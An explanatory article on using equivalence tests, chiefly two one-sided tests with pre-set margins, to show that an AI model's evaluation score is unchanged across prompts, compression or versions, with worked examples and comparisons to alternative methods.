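# Equivalence testing and paired tests for showing that an AI evaluation score is unchanged across conditions

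## Why does "no significant difference" not show that a score is unchanged?

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that two quantities differ by too little to matter. It comes from pharmacology, where researchers sometimes need to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. AI developers face a similar task when they store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to cut costs, reword a prompt, or release a new version, and want to show that the model scores as well as before. For models compressed by lowering precision, the usual evidence is that the old and new scores are within a fraction of a point of each other, according to Singh (2026) in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. A more careful developer also runs a significance test and reports that it found no significant difference. But this result doesn't show that the difference is too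 small to matter, because a developer can also get it by measuring too imprecisely to detect a real change.

### What a score estimates

In an evaluation run, a model answers a list of items, each a question or prompt, and each answer receives a score. A metric summarises the run in one number. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. A condition is one setting of whatever the evaluator varies between runs, such as the prompt wording, weight precision or model version. A "point" means one percentage point, so a fall from 74% to 73% accuracy is one point.

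The score from a run is an estimate, partly because the items are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score.

Models also answer differently from run to run. Most choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory remove the randomness, but scores still varied between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different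 order can change which word a model chooses. The order depends on factors such as the hardware and which other requests the machine is processing. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) repeated an identical command at temperature zero, and 1.31% of about 25,000 items changed between right and wrong, though overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points.

Scores on larger evaluations tend to vary less between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that almost 90% of its results varied by less than one point across three runs. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

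The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.98 points for a model that gets 74% of 2,000 items right. Four times as many items would halve it. The formula covers both sources of error, and the model's own randomness can account for a large share. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions, that randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

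How much of this error matters depends on what the evaluator is claiming. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. If a model always gave the same answers and the evaluator cared only about the benchmark's questions, the difference between two runs would be the true difference, and no statistics would be needed. A claim about generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it must also allow for chance in which questions were chosen. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who says that a new prompt leaves a model's arithmetic unchanged usually means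 arithmetic in general, and so needs to test generalized accuracy.

### A difference test on 2,000 questions

Suppose that a model answers 2,000 questions under prompt A and then the same 2,000 under prompt B, with these results:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 1,380 | 100 | 1,480 |
| Wrong under A | 90 | 430 | 520 |
| Total | 1,470 | 530 | 2,000 |

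Accuracy is 74.0% under A and 73.5% under B. The evaluator wants to report that changing the wording makes no difference on questions of this kind.

The conventional next step is a difference test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester tries to reject, is that the true difference is zero. The test reduces the data to a test statistic, a single number that grows as the data depart from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that every other assumption behind the calculation must hold too, including the assumption that nobody picked the result for publication because of its p-value. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant",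 and the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

For right-or-wrong answers to the same questions, the standard choice is a test that the statistician McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the questions on which the two conditions disagree, here 100 in one direction and 90 in the other:

(100 − 90)² / (100 + 90) = 0.53

The p-value is about 0.47. If the prompts were equally accurate, almost half of all such evaluations would show an imbalance at least this large, so the result is far from significant. Many researchers would now report that the prompt had no effect on accuracy.

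Other hypotheses fit the data just as well as "no change". The evaluator could also test the hypothesis that prompt B truly lowers the score by one point. The observed fall of half a point is midway between zero and one, so this hypothesis also gets a p-value of about 0.47. An evaluator who accepts "no change" because of that p-value has equally good grounds to accept "one point worse". A fall of half a point fits the data better than either. As Greenland and colleagues describe, a p-value above 0.05 shows only that zero is one of the many values that the data fail to rule out.

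A 95% confidence interval contains all the values of the true difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. If the method is valid for the data, 95% of the intervals from repeated studies contain the true value. The standard error of the difference between the two prompts is 0.69 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.96 times that on either side of the estimate, from a loss of 1.85 points under prompt B to a gain of 0.85.

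### What the test leaves unguarded

A difference test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means reporting a change when there is none. The 0.05 threshold limits the risk of this to 5%. A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, which here means missing a real change. Nothing in the procedure limits the risk of this, which depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If prompt B really lowered the score by one point, and the two prompts still gave different results on about 9.5% of questions, as they do in the table, an evaluation of 2,000 questions would detect the loss only about 31% of the time. In the other 69% of cases, the evaluator would find no significant difference and, by the usual reading, declare the score unchanged.

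The flaw is easier to see in a much smaller evaluation. Suppose the model answers only 20 questions, getting 15 right under prompt A and 12 of the same 15 right under prompt B, with no new successes. Accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, but McNemar's statistic is 3 and the p-value is about 0.08 (0.25 by an exact calculation, which is better suited to such small counts), so the result is again "no significant difference". Anyone who takes that result as proof of an unchanged score in the large evaluation must also take it as proof here, despite the 15-point drop. As Singh writes of compressed models, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable", so on this reading, asking fewer questions would make it easier to show that a model has not changed.

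The larger evaluation is more informative than the smaller one. Its confidence interval excludes a loss of more than about two points, while the interval from 20 questions excludes hardly any possible loss. But both evaluations give the same verdict, because a non-significant result can have two causes, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains. There may be no meaningful difference, or there may be one that the study had too few observations, or too noisy ones, to detect. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to look at the interval and decide whether a loss of 1.85 points would matter, which a difference test does not assess.

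### When a trivial difference is significant

The same test fails in the opposite direction when the number of items is large. If the model in the worked example answers 20,000 questions instead of 2,000 at the same rates, it gets 1,000 questions right only under A and 900 only under B. The gap is still half a point, but McNemar's statistic is ten times larger, at 5.26, and the p-value drops to 0.02. At these rates, the result becomes significant at about 14,600 questions. With enough questions, any true difference other than zero, however small, will become significant.

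Kübler and colleagues ran an evaluation of that size, comparing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that stored part of its working memory as 8-bit numbers. Over 20,282 items the 8-bit version scored 0.29 points lower, and a one-sided test for a loss gave a p-value of 0.025. This is good evidence that the 8-bit version is slightly worse. The difference may not matter in practice, and Kübler and colleagues say that an optimised model can be useful despite some loss of accuracy. But a developer who had promised "no significant difference" between these two models would have broken the promise with 20,000 items and might well have kept it with 2,000.

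### How common the mistake is

For decades, statisticians have warned against taking a non-significant result to mean that there is no effect, without much success. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles published in *Social Psychological and Personality Science* up to August 2016. In almost all of them, the authors had inferred that there was no effect from a non-significant test. Psychologists who write "no effect" therefore tend to mean that a test was non-significant, but the count does not measure how often they make this mistake, because it leaves out everyone who reported a non-significant result in other words.

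Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals that discussed a non-significant result. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect. Their coding was strict, because it counted soft phrases such as "the groups were similar", and when an article contained several statements, the coders chose the most revealing one, which was often the mistaken one. But even on a narrower count, 54% to 62% of articles plainly claimed that there was no effect in the population at large. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that an effect existed and the study had missed it, and none named the smallest effect that its authors would have cared about. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reports a similar problem in top economics journals, where over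 72% of abstracts with a non-significant finding claim that there is no meaningful relationship.

Presentation can influence whether readers take a non-significant result to mean no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies of how people understand statistics, describes an experiment with Australian students. Of those who saw non-significant results presented as significance tests, 39% concluded that there was no effect, against 13% of those who saw confidence intervals. A confidence interval shows which differences are still possible, but it doesn't help the reader decide which of them are too small to matter.

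### Reversing the burden of proof

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, because finite data always leave a range of values open, but a study can show that the difference is smaller than a stated amount. An equivalence test therefore needs a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, which the evaluator sets before seeing the data. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject it. In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), one test has to show that the difference is above the lower end of the margin, and the other that it is below the upper end.

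A difference test and an equivalence test check different claims, so any combination of results is possible. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, works through an invented study of whether carrying heavy boxes affects people's mood. The researchers set the margin at half a point on the rating scale, the smallest difference they said would matter. Average mood is 0.32 lower among the carriers. With 15 people in each group, the difference test gives p = 0.42, which many authors would write up as "mood did not differ". But the equivalence test also fails, because the data cannot rule out a drop of more than half a point, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, both tests succeed, showing that mood differs but by less than the margin.

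Some AI researchers already test for equivalence. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), a study of how to shorten the reasoning that models write out, states that failing to reject a difference of zero is not equivalence, and instead tests whether accuracy stays within two points of the original. With that margin, the 20-question evaluation would have been inconclusive, and its small size would have counted against the claim of no change. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the score is the same, whereas a difference test puts it on the sceptic, who has more trouble proving a change when the study is weak.

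## How do two one-sided tests establish equivalence?

To show that prompt B leaves accuracy unchanged, the evaluator has to rule out every change large enough to matter, in either direction. The test needs only the margin (the smallest change that matters), the observed difference and its standard error. Justifying the margin is usually harder than carrying out the test. In the worked example, the evaluator set the margin at 2 points before running the model, accuracy fell by 0.5 points under prompt B, and the standard error of that difference was 0.689 points. The standard error is that small partly because the model answered the same questions under both prompts.

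### Splitting the null hypothesis

Write δ for the true difference (B's accuracy minus A's) and Δ for the margin. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is

δ ≤ −Δ or δ ≥ Δ

and the alternative, which the evaluator hopes to establish, is −Δ < δ < Δ. The null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers many values of δ. It also has two separate pieces, large losses and large gains, and TOST gives each piece its own test. The lower test has the null hypothesis δ ≤ −Δ, so rejecting it shows that B is not worse by the margin or more. The upper test has the null hypothesis δ ≥ Δ, so rejecting it shows that B is not better by the margin or more. If both tests reject, the true difference must lie inside the margin.

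Both are ordinary one-sided tests, except that they compare the observed difference *d* with an end of the margin instead of with zero. Their statistics are

*L* = (*d* + Δ) / SE and *U* = (*d* − Δ) / SE

where SE is the standard error. *L* is the number of standard errors by which the estimate lies above the lower end of the margin. *U* is the same measure for the upper end, so it is negative when the estimate lies below that end. At the 5% level, the evaluator declares equivalence only if *L* is at least 1.645 and *U* is at most −1.645. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in a given direction 5% of the time. In small samples the threshold is somewhat higher, because the standard error is itself uncertain.

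Testing the two ends of the equivalence range is enough, because rejecting a difference at one end also rejects every larger difference in the same direction. If the data would be surprising under a true loss of exactly 2 points, they would be even more surprising under a loss of 3.

For the two prompts, the statistics are

*L* = (−0.5 + 2) / 0.689 = 2.18 and *U* = (−0.5 − 2) / 0.689 = −3.63

with p-values of about 0.015 and 0.0001. Both tests reject, so the evaluator can report that the prompts are equivalent to within 2 points. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two, 0.015, because the claim of equivalence fails if either half of it fails.

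Researchers often report only the test with the larger p-value, because if that test rejects, the other does too. Lakens gives the example of an attempt to replicate a finding that exposure to organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. The two groups differed by 0.03 on a seven-point scale, and the margin was 0.384. The test statistics were 3.14 and −2.69, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so only the second test needs to be reported.

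### Why each test can use the full 5%

Running several tests usually raises the risk of a false result. If nothing has changed, someone who runs two independent difference tests at the 5% level and reports a change when either is significant will be wrong 9.75% of the time. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter, for instance by halving its threshold. TOST doesn't need this, because a false claim of equivalence requires both tests to reject.

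The proof is short. Suppose that the prompts are not equivalent. The true difference then lies beyond one end of the margin, and it cannot lie beyond both, since B cannot be at least 2 points worse and at least 2 points better at once. Say that B is worse. The null hypothesis of the lower test is then true, so that test rejects at most 5% of the time. A claim of equivalence needs this rejection and also a rejection by the upper test, and adding a condition can only make an event rarer:

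P(both reject) ≤ P(lower test rejects) ≤ 5%

If B is better by the margin or more, the same argument applies to the upper test. The risk of falsely claiming equivalence is therefore at most 5% whenever the true difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the margin.

In the example, the risk is very close to that limit. With a standard error of 0.689 points, the observed difference must fall between −0.87 and +0.87 to pass both tests. If B were truly 2 points worse, the observed difference would be above −0.87 in 5% of evaluations, and above +0.87 in fewer than 2 in 100,000. Halving the significance threshold of each test would cut the risk to about 2.5%, but the evaluator would miss more cases of real equivalence.

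TOST is an intersection-union test. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast this with the union-intersection method, in which running each test at the 5% level gives an overall error rate above 5%, so each test has to be stricter. TOST needs no such correction, and an evaluator who is used to correcting for multiple tests may weaken it by applying one.

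### Why the interval is 90% and not 95%

An evaluator can reach the same conclusion from a confidence interval. The lower test rejects when (*d* + Δ)/SE is at least 1.645, that is, when *d* − 1.645 SE is at or above −Δ. The upper test rejects when *d* + 1.645 SE is at or below Δ. These two values are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, so TOST declares equivalence exactly when that interval lies within −Δ to +Δ. For the two prompts, the interval runs from −1.63 to +0.63, which is inside the range from −2 to +2.

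A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because only one of the two kinds of miss can lead to a false claim of equivalence. The interval lies wholly above the true value 5% of the time and wholly below it another 5%. Suppose that B is truly 2 points worse. An interval wholly above −2 can lead to a false claim of equivalence, but an interval wholly below −2 cannot.

The 95% interval in the example, from −1.85 to +0.85, also fits inside the margin, so using it instead of the 90% interval makes no difference here. With a margin of 1.75 points, the lower test would give a statistic of 1.81 and a p-value of 0.035, and the 90% interval would fit, but the 95% interval would extend below −1.75. Requiring the 95% interval to fit is equivalent to running each test at the 2.5% level. An evaluator may prefer this stricter standard, but should call it a 2.5% test.

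A 5% equivalence test matches a 90% interval only if the interval leaves out 5% at each end. A 90% interval that left out 9% at one end and 1% at the other would allow a false claim of equivalence up to 9% of the time. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, Berger and Hsu (1996) call the general belief that 5% equivalence tests correspond to 90% intervals a misconception that leads to incorrect practice. They prefer to construct 95% intervals that correspond to the 5% test. An evaluator who uses the ordinary symmetrical interval will reach the same verdict as with TOST, and the proof for the two tests guarantees the error rate.

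### Running a difference test as well

An evaluator can run a difference test alongside TOST, and Lakens describes the four possible combinations of results. The table shows one evaluation for each combination, all with a margin of 2 points. The top row is the worked example.

| Questions | Right only under A | Right only under B | Change (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
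|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 90 | −0.5 | −1.63 to +0.63 | −1.85 to +0.85 | Not shown | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 900 | −0.5 | −0.86 to −0.14 | −0.93 to −0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 120 | 70 | −2.5 | −3.63 to −1.37 | −3.85 to −1.15 | Yes | Not shown |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | −0.5 | −4.08 to +3.08 | −4.77 to +3.77 | Not shown | Not shown |

The evaluation with 20,000 questions shows that accuracy differs between the prompts, but by less than 2 points, so the prompts are equivalent at this margin. The 8-bit Llama model that Kübler and colleagues tested would get the same two results at this margin. With only 200 questions, neither the difference test nor the equivalence test rejects its null hypothesis, so the evaluator should report the result as inconclusive.

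In the remaining case, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, the difference test is significant and TOST fails. These results do not show that B is worse by an amount that matters, because the 95% interval includes losses as small as 1.15 points, which would not matter. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, criticise combining TOST with a difference test for this reason. A significant difference plus a failed equivalence test does not show that the difference exceeds the margin, because neither test has that as its alternative hypothesis.

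Three-sided testing, which Goeman, Solari and Stijnen proposed in medical statistics in 2010, keeps TOST and adds two tests, one for whether the true difference is below the lower end of the margin and one for whether it is above the upper end. The evaluator then reaches one of four verdicts: worse by more than the margin, equivalent, better by more than the margin, or inconclusive. A loss of 2.5 points over 2,000 questions would be inconclusive, although it would be evidence of some loss. If A alone had been right on 145 questions and B alone on 45, the loss would be 5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.33 to −3.67. The whole interval lies below −2, the lower end of the margin, so the verdict would be "worse by more than the margin".

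The added tests must each use a threshold of 2.5%, while the two TOST tests each keep 5%. When the true difference lies inside the margin, "B is worse by more than 2 points" and "B is better by more than 2 points" are both false, so the evaluator has two chances to make a false claim and must divide the 5% between them. The evaluator therefore uses the 90% interval to judge equivalence and the 95% interval to judge whether the difference exceeds the margin. (Isager and Fitzgerald swap the formulas for these two intervals in one passage, though their percentages are right.) The added tests do not reduce the chance of establishing equivalence.

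Isager and Fitzgerald illustrate the method with an imaginary company that tests a sales tactic and regards a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales as negligible. The company will ban the tactic if it is shown to reduce sales by more than that, require it if it is shown to increase them by more than that, let branches choose if the effect is shown to be negligible, and otherwise keep collecting data. With a standard error of $3,000, even an observed loss of $15,500 is inconclusive, because the 95% interval extends slightly into the negligible range. An AI developer could use the same four outcomes to decide, for example, whether to adopt a cheaper version of a model.

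Isager and Fitzgerald recommend adding a difference test to the three-sided method when the margin may change in future. For example, a loss of half a point may be negligible now but important to someone who later uses the same model for a more demanding purpose. Adding the test requires no further correction.

### When only a loss matters

A developer who compresses a model to save money may only need to rule out a loss as large as the margin, since an improvement would be welcome. The developer can then use a non-inferiority test, which is the lower of the two tests in TOST. If it rejects the null hypothesis, the developer can conclude that any loss is smaller than the margin. For the two prompts, the statistic is 2.18 and the p-value is 0.015, as before, and the developer can state with 95% confidence that any loss is smaller than 1.63 points.

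Non-inferiority is a weaker claim than equivalence. If B had scored 3 points higher than A with the same standard error, the lower test would have rejected, with a statistic of about 7.3, but the upper test would have failed to reject. The tests would then show that B is non-inferior to A, but not that the two are equivalent. That result is useful for choosing a prompt, but it doesn't show that the model's accuracy is independent of wording, because a 3-point gain from rewording is as much a sign of sensitivity as a 3-point loss.

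Evaluators who care more about losses than gains, or the reverse, can use an asymmetric margin. Lakens notes that the two ends need not be the same distance from zero, and moving the upper end to infinity turns TOST into a non-inferiority test. The original finding behind the organic food replication was about an effect in one direction, so the researchers could have tested only the end of the margin on that side.

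An evaluator who fails to show equivalence may still report non-inferiority if the lower test was significant at the 5% level. The evaluator does not need to correct for running two tests, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin, so at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true and wrongly rejected. But the evaluator should say that equivalence was the original aim, or readers will not know that the upper test failed.

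### The rule that TOST replaced

Testing against the smallest difference of practical interest goes back at least to a 1954 paper by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, according to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, gave TOST its standard form. His 1987 paper, *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, dealt with studies of whether two formulations of a drug, such as a brand-name product and a generic copy, reach the bloodstream to the same extent. The statistician Westlake had already recommended checking whether a confidence interval fits inside the margin, and Schuirmann showed that TOST leads to the same conclusions.

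The main alternative to two one-sided tests was the "power approach", a more careful version of the argument from "no significant difference". Researchers first tested for a difference between the drugs at the 5% level. If the result was not significant, they estimated the test's power to detect a true difference as large as the margin. If the power was at least 80%, they concluded that the drugs were equivalent, reasoning that the test would probably have detected a difference of that size.

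For the two prompts, the power approach supports equivalence, as TOST does, because the difference is not significant and the estimated power to detect a 2-point change is about 83%. With 20,000 questions and the same half-point fall, the difference becomes significant, so the power approach no longer supports equivalence, even though the estimate is just as close to zero and more than three times as precise.

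Schuirmann demonstrated this fault with a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a trial with 12 subjects. Under the power approach, an observed difference of 10 units counts as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2. TOST gives the opposite results. With so few subjects, it requires the estimate to be at least 1.81 standard errors inside the margin. The estimate is 10 units inside, which is 1.67 standard errors in the noisier study and 5 in the more precise one. As precision improves, the range of observed differences accepted as equivalent shrinks towards zero under the power approach but widens towards the full margin under TOST.

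The power approach also fails to control the risk of falsely claiming equivalence. Schuirmann calculated how often each method declares equivalence when the true difference is exactly as large as the margin. For TOST at the 5% level, the rate never exceeds 5%. For the power approach, the rate depends on the study's precision, and its peak rises with the size of the study, from 0.060 for 10 degrees of freedom to 0.096 for 40 and 0.119 for 100, approaching 0.20. In almost any real study, the rate is neither the 5% that many users assumed from the level of the difference test nor the 20% that others assumed because they required 80% power.

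Past the peak, the error rate of the power approach falls almost to zero. Schuirmann did not regard this as an advantage, because a method that hardly ever declares equivalence wrongly in precise studies also misses much real equivalence. When the margin is eight times the standard error, for example 2 points with a standard error of 0.25, the power approach declares equivalence 95% of the time if the true difference is zero. If the true difference is 60% of the margin, or 1.2 points, it almost never does, while TOST declares equivalence more than 90% of the time. AI evaluations with tens of thousands of items can easily be this precise, so the power approach would suit them badly.

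In one of Schuirmann's comparisons, the power approach had more power than TOST when the true difference was towards the edges of the margin. This comparison used the precision at which the power approach's error rate peaks at 0.096, so its extra power came from nearly double the permitted error rate. When Schuirmann ran TOST at the 9.5% level instead of 5%, TOST did as well as the power approach or better across the whole margin.

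### Is TOST too cautious when the data are noisy?

TOST can fail to detect equivalence in small or noisy studies. In the evaluation with 200 questions, the 90% interval extends 3.6 points on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside a margin of 2 points. Even if the two prompts had received identical scores with the same number of disagreements, the evaluator could not have declared equivalence. In such a study, the chance of correctly declaring equivalence is practically zero, and the risk of falsely declaring it is also practically zero instead of 5%.

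The power of TOST falls towards zero as the noise increases, even if the true difference is zero. *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997) treats this as a defect. It makes TOST biased, meaning that its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis is sometimes lower than its permitted chance of rejecting a true one. The paper constructs an unbiased test with the same 5% error rate, which declares equivalence whenever TOST does and in some further cases, so its power is always higher. In one of the paper's calculations, with a standard error of 0.55 times the margin and no true difference, the new test had almost double the power of TOST.

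The extra power comes from declaring equivalence in very noisy studies. An earlier method by the statisticians Hauck and Anderson does the same and is easier to follow. Its p-value is the gap between the p-values of the two one-sided tests, whereas TOST uses the larger of them. Schuirmann imagined a study in which the two p-values were 0.44 and 0.40. Neither is close to small enough to rule out a difference that matters, but the gap is 0.04, so the study passes Hauck and Anderson's test for equivalence.

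Hauck and Anderson's method can report the strongest possible evidence of equivalence even when an AI evaluation is tiny. Suppose that a model answers 20 questions under each of two prompts, and each prompt succeeds on one question where the other fails. The observed difference is zero and the standard error is about 7 points. With a margin of 2 points, each one-sided test has a p-value of roughly 0.39, so TOST gives 0.39, while Hauck and Anderson's method gives a p-value of zero. The normal approximation is poor with so few questions, but 20 questions would still be too few to be informative with a better calculation.

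In *The Emperor's New Tests*, Perlman and Wu (1999) argue that equivalence tests should not aim to be unbiased, because data that cannot distinguish a large loss from a large gain cannot show that both are absent. In their fable, an emperor dismisses a young statistician whose more powerful test would declare equivalence from an estimate of zero even if the variance were astronomically large. They write that "more observations are needed, not Better New Tests" when a study is too noisy for TOST.

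Berger and Hsu, who had proposed a more powerful test, defended such tests by saying that size, power and unbiasedness "are more fundamental than ‘intuition’" (quoted by Perlman and Wu). Brown and colleagues looked for a basic principle that would rule out declaring equivalence from very noisy data and did not find one, but they offered versions of their test that exclude the most awkward cases, including those where the estimate itself lies outside the margin. One version never accepts equivalence once the noise passes a certain level, and it still has more power than TOST. Schuirmann also saw real advantages in Hauck and Anderson's method when the margin is between about 1 and 2.5 times the standard error, and suggested that a compromise might be best.

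For evaluators, the objection to the unbounded tests is strong because these tests, like the "no significant difference" rule, let a poor study count in favour of the claim. The truncated version avoids the worst of this, but it has no simple formula and offers little when the evaluation is properly planned. According to Brown and colleagues, the gain is negligible when the standard error is less than 0.4 times the margin or when the highest power exceeds 80%. In the worked example, the standard error is 0.34 times the margin. These drawbacks of the alternatives are good reasons for TOST to have remained the standard test, as it already was in 1997, when American and European drug regulators both recommended it.

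### Bayesian alternatives

A p-value of 0.015 does not mean there is a 1.5% chance that the prompts differ by 2 points or more. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior distribution describing how plausible each value of the true difference was before the evaluation, then updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

Bayesians call the range within the margin the "region of practical equivalence", a term that *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces to Kruschke. The analyst can calculate how much of the posterior distribution lies inside it. If all values of the true difference were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the two prompts differ by less than 2 points is about 98.5%. This is one minus the sum of the two p-values from TOST, so with this prior the Bayesian calculation adds no information. A different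 prior can change the result. An evaluator who had seen many rewordings lower this model's score by 3 or 4 points would start with more belief in a large loss and arrive at a lower probability of equivalence. TOST does not use such knowledge, but it limits the rate of false claims of equivalence to 5% whatever the true difference is, which a Bayesian probability does not by itself guarantee.

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. A common version compares the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero with an alternative that assigns probability to a range of possible differences. The result depends on how wide that range is. If the alternative is a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the data from the two prompts favour "exactly zero" by a factor of 2.4. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the factor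 is 11, because the alternative then puts most of its probability on large changes that did not occur. With 20,000 questions and a standard deviation of 2 points, the factor drops to 0.7, slightly against "exactly zero", although the observed fall is still only half a point. This kind of Bayes factor therefore cannot replace an equivalence test, because it assesses whether there is any difference at all, not whether the difference is smaller than the margin.

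Lakens recommends equivalence tests partly because researchers can use them without changing their statistical philosophy. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objects more radically that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and not purely an inference. Decision analysis assigns a loss to each possible mistake and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In Lindley's example, its result differs seriously from that of the usual significance tests. A developer deciding whether to release a compressed model could take the same approach, weighing the money saved against the harm from lower accuracy. But outside readers who valued those things differently could not reuse the developer's verdict, whereas they could compare a published 90% interval with their own margin.

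## How large a difference should count as no change?

An equivalence test shows only that a difference is smaller than the margin, so the margin determines what the evaluator is claiming. The two prompts in the worked example passed at a margin of 2 points. At a margin of 1 point, the lower test gives

*L* = (−0.5 + 1) / 0.689 = 0.73

with a p-value of 0.23, so the same 2,000 questions no longer show equivalence. The verdict switches at about 1.63 points, the distance from zero to the far end of the 90% confidence interval.

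Any result passes an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. Even the 20-question evaluation, in which accuracy fell by 15 points, would pass at a margin of 30. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares designs for routing text among a model's specialised sub-networks, tests for equivalence at three margins. Five of ten pairs of designs are equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss (the error measure that training minimises), and all ten are at 0.03. The word "equivalent" means little without the margin, and Lakens asks authors who use the word in an abstract to state the margin there too. Singh, whose audit found no margins in published claims about compressed models, uses 2 points.

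### Why the margin comes before the data

An evaluator who has already seen the confidence interval can always pick a margin wide enough to contain it. Suppose the evaluator regards 2 points as the smallest loss that matters, but falls back on a margin of 3 whenever the test at 2 fails. If prompt B were truly 2 points worse, this fallback would raise the chance of declaring the prompts equivalent from 5% to 42%. It would still be correct to say that the prompts differ by less than 3 points, but it is a mistake to treat 3 points as negligible only because the test at 2 failed.

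*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of models that use software tools, used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons fell within it. The paper labels the analysis exploratory and acknowledges that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

### Margins based on consequences

The most direct way to set a margin is to work out what a wrong decision would cost. Suppose prompt B is shorter and saves a developer $10,000 a month, the model answers a million questions a month, and each wrong answer costs 50 cents to correct. Each point of lost accuracy then adds 10,000 errors and $5,000 in monthly costs, so a 2-point loss cancels the saving. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), on using language models to simulate people's responses in experiments, also bases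 the margin on the intended use and fixes it in advance in the units of the quantity compared.

This method gives the margin a practical meaning, but the harm from an error is often a guess, and some errors are much worse than others. A margin that suits one use may also be too wide for another. Drug regulators avoid this problem by setting a common figure, such as a 20% difference, but Lakens doubts that psychology will or should have such rules. Without them, an evaluator can only say that a loss is too small to matter for a particular purpose.

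Another option is the smallest gap that would change a ranking or a decision to release a model. If a model leads its nearest rival by 3 points, it can lose less than 3 points and stay ahead, if the rival's score does not change. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points when comparing its top group of models, because the gap between groups is 30 to 48 points. Outsiders can easily check such a margin. But the gaps depend on which other models exist, so a new release could change the margin. Two rivals a tenth of a point apart would require a margin too tight for most evaluations to test.

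A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee stable scores. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 companion chatbots by having a language model play the user. Replacing that simulated user with a prompted general-purpose model raised every chatbot's score, by 0.52 points, but moved none of them more than two places. Retraining the simulator instead, without information about when a user should open up, moved chatbots by up to three places with no detectable change in their scores. An evaluator who cares about both the ranking and the scores needs a margin for each.

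### Margins based on earlier measurements

An evaluator can also set the margin at a fraction of a known effect. For example, if moving to the next larger model raises accuracy by 8 points, the margin could be a quarter of that gain, or 2 points. This helps readers judge the margin's size, although the choice of a quarter is still a judgement and the estimate of 8 points may be wrong. The fraction should be well below one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, uses a margin of 5 points, which is also its threshold for one of the effects it studies. A result could therefore pass the test even if there were an effect just below that threshold. The paper relies more on a fine-tuning experiment in which the difference was only 0.9 points.

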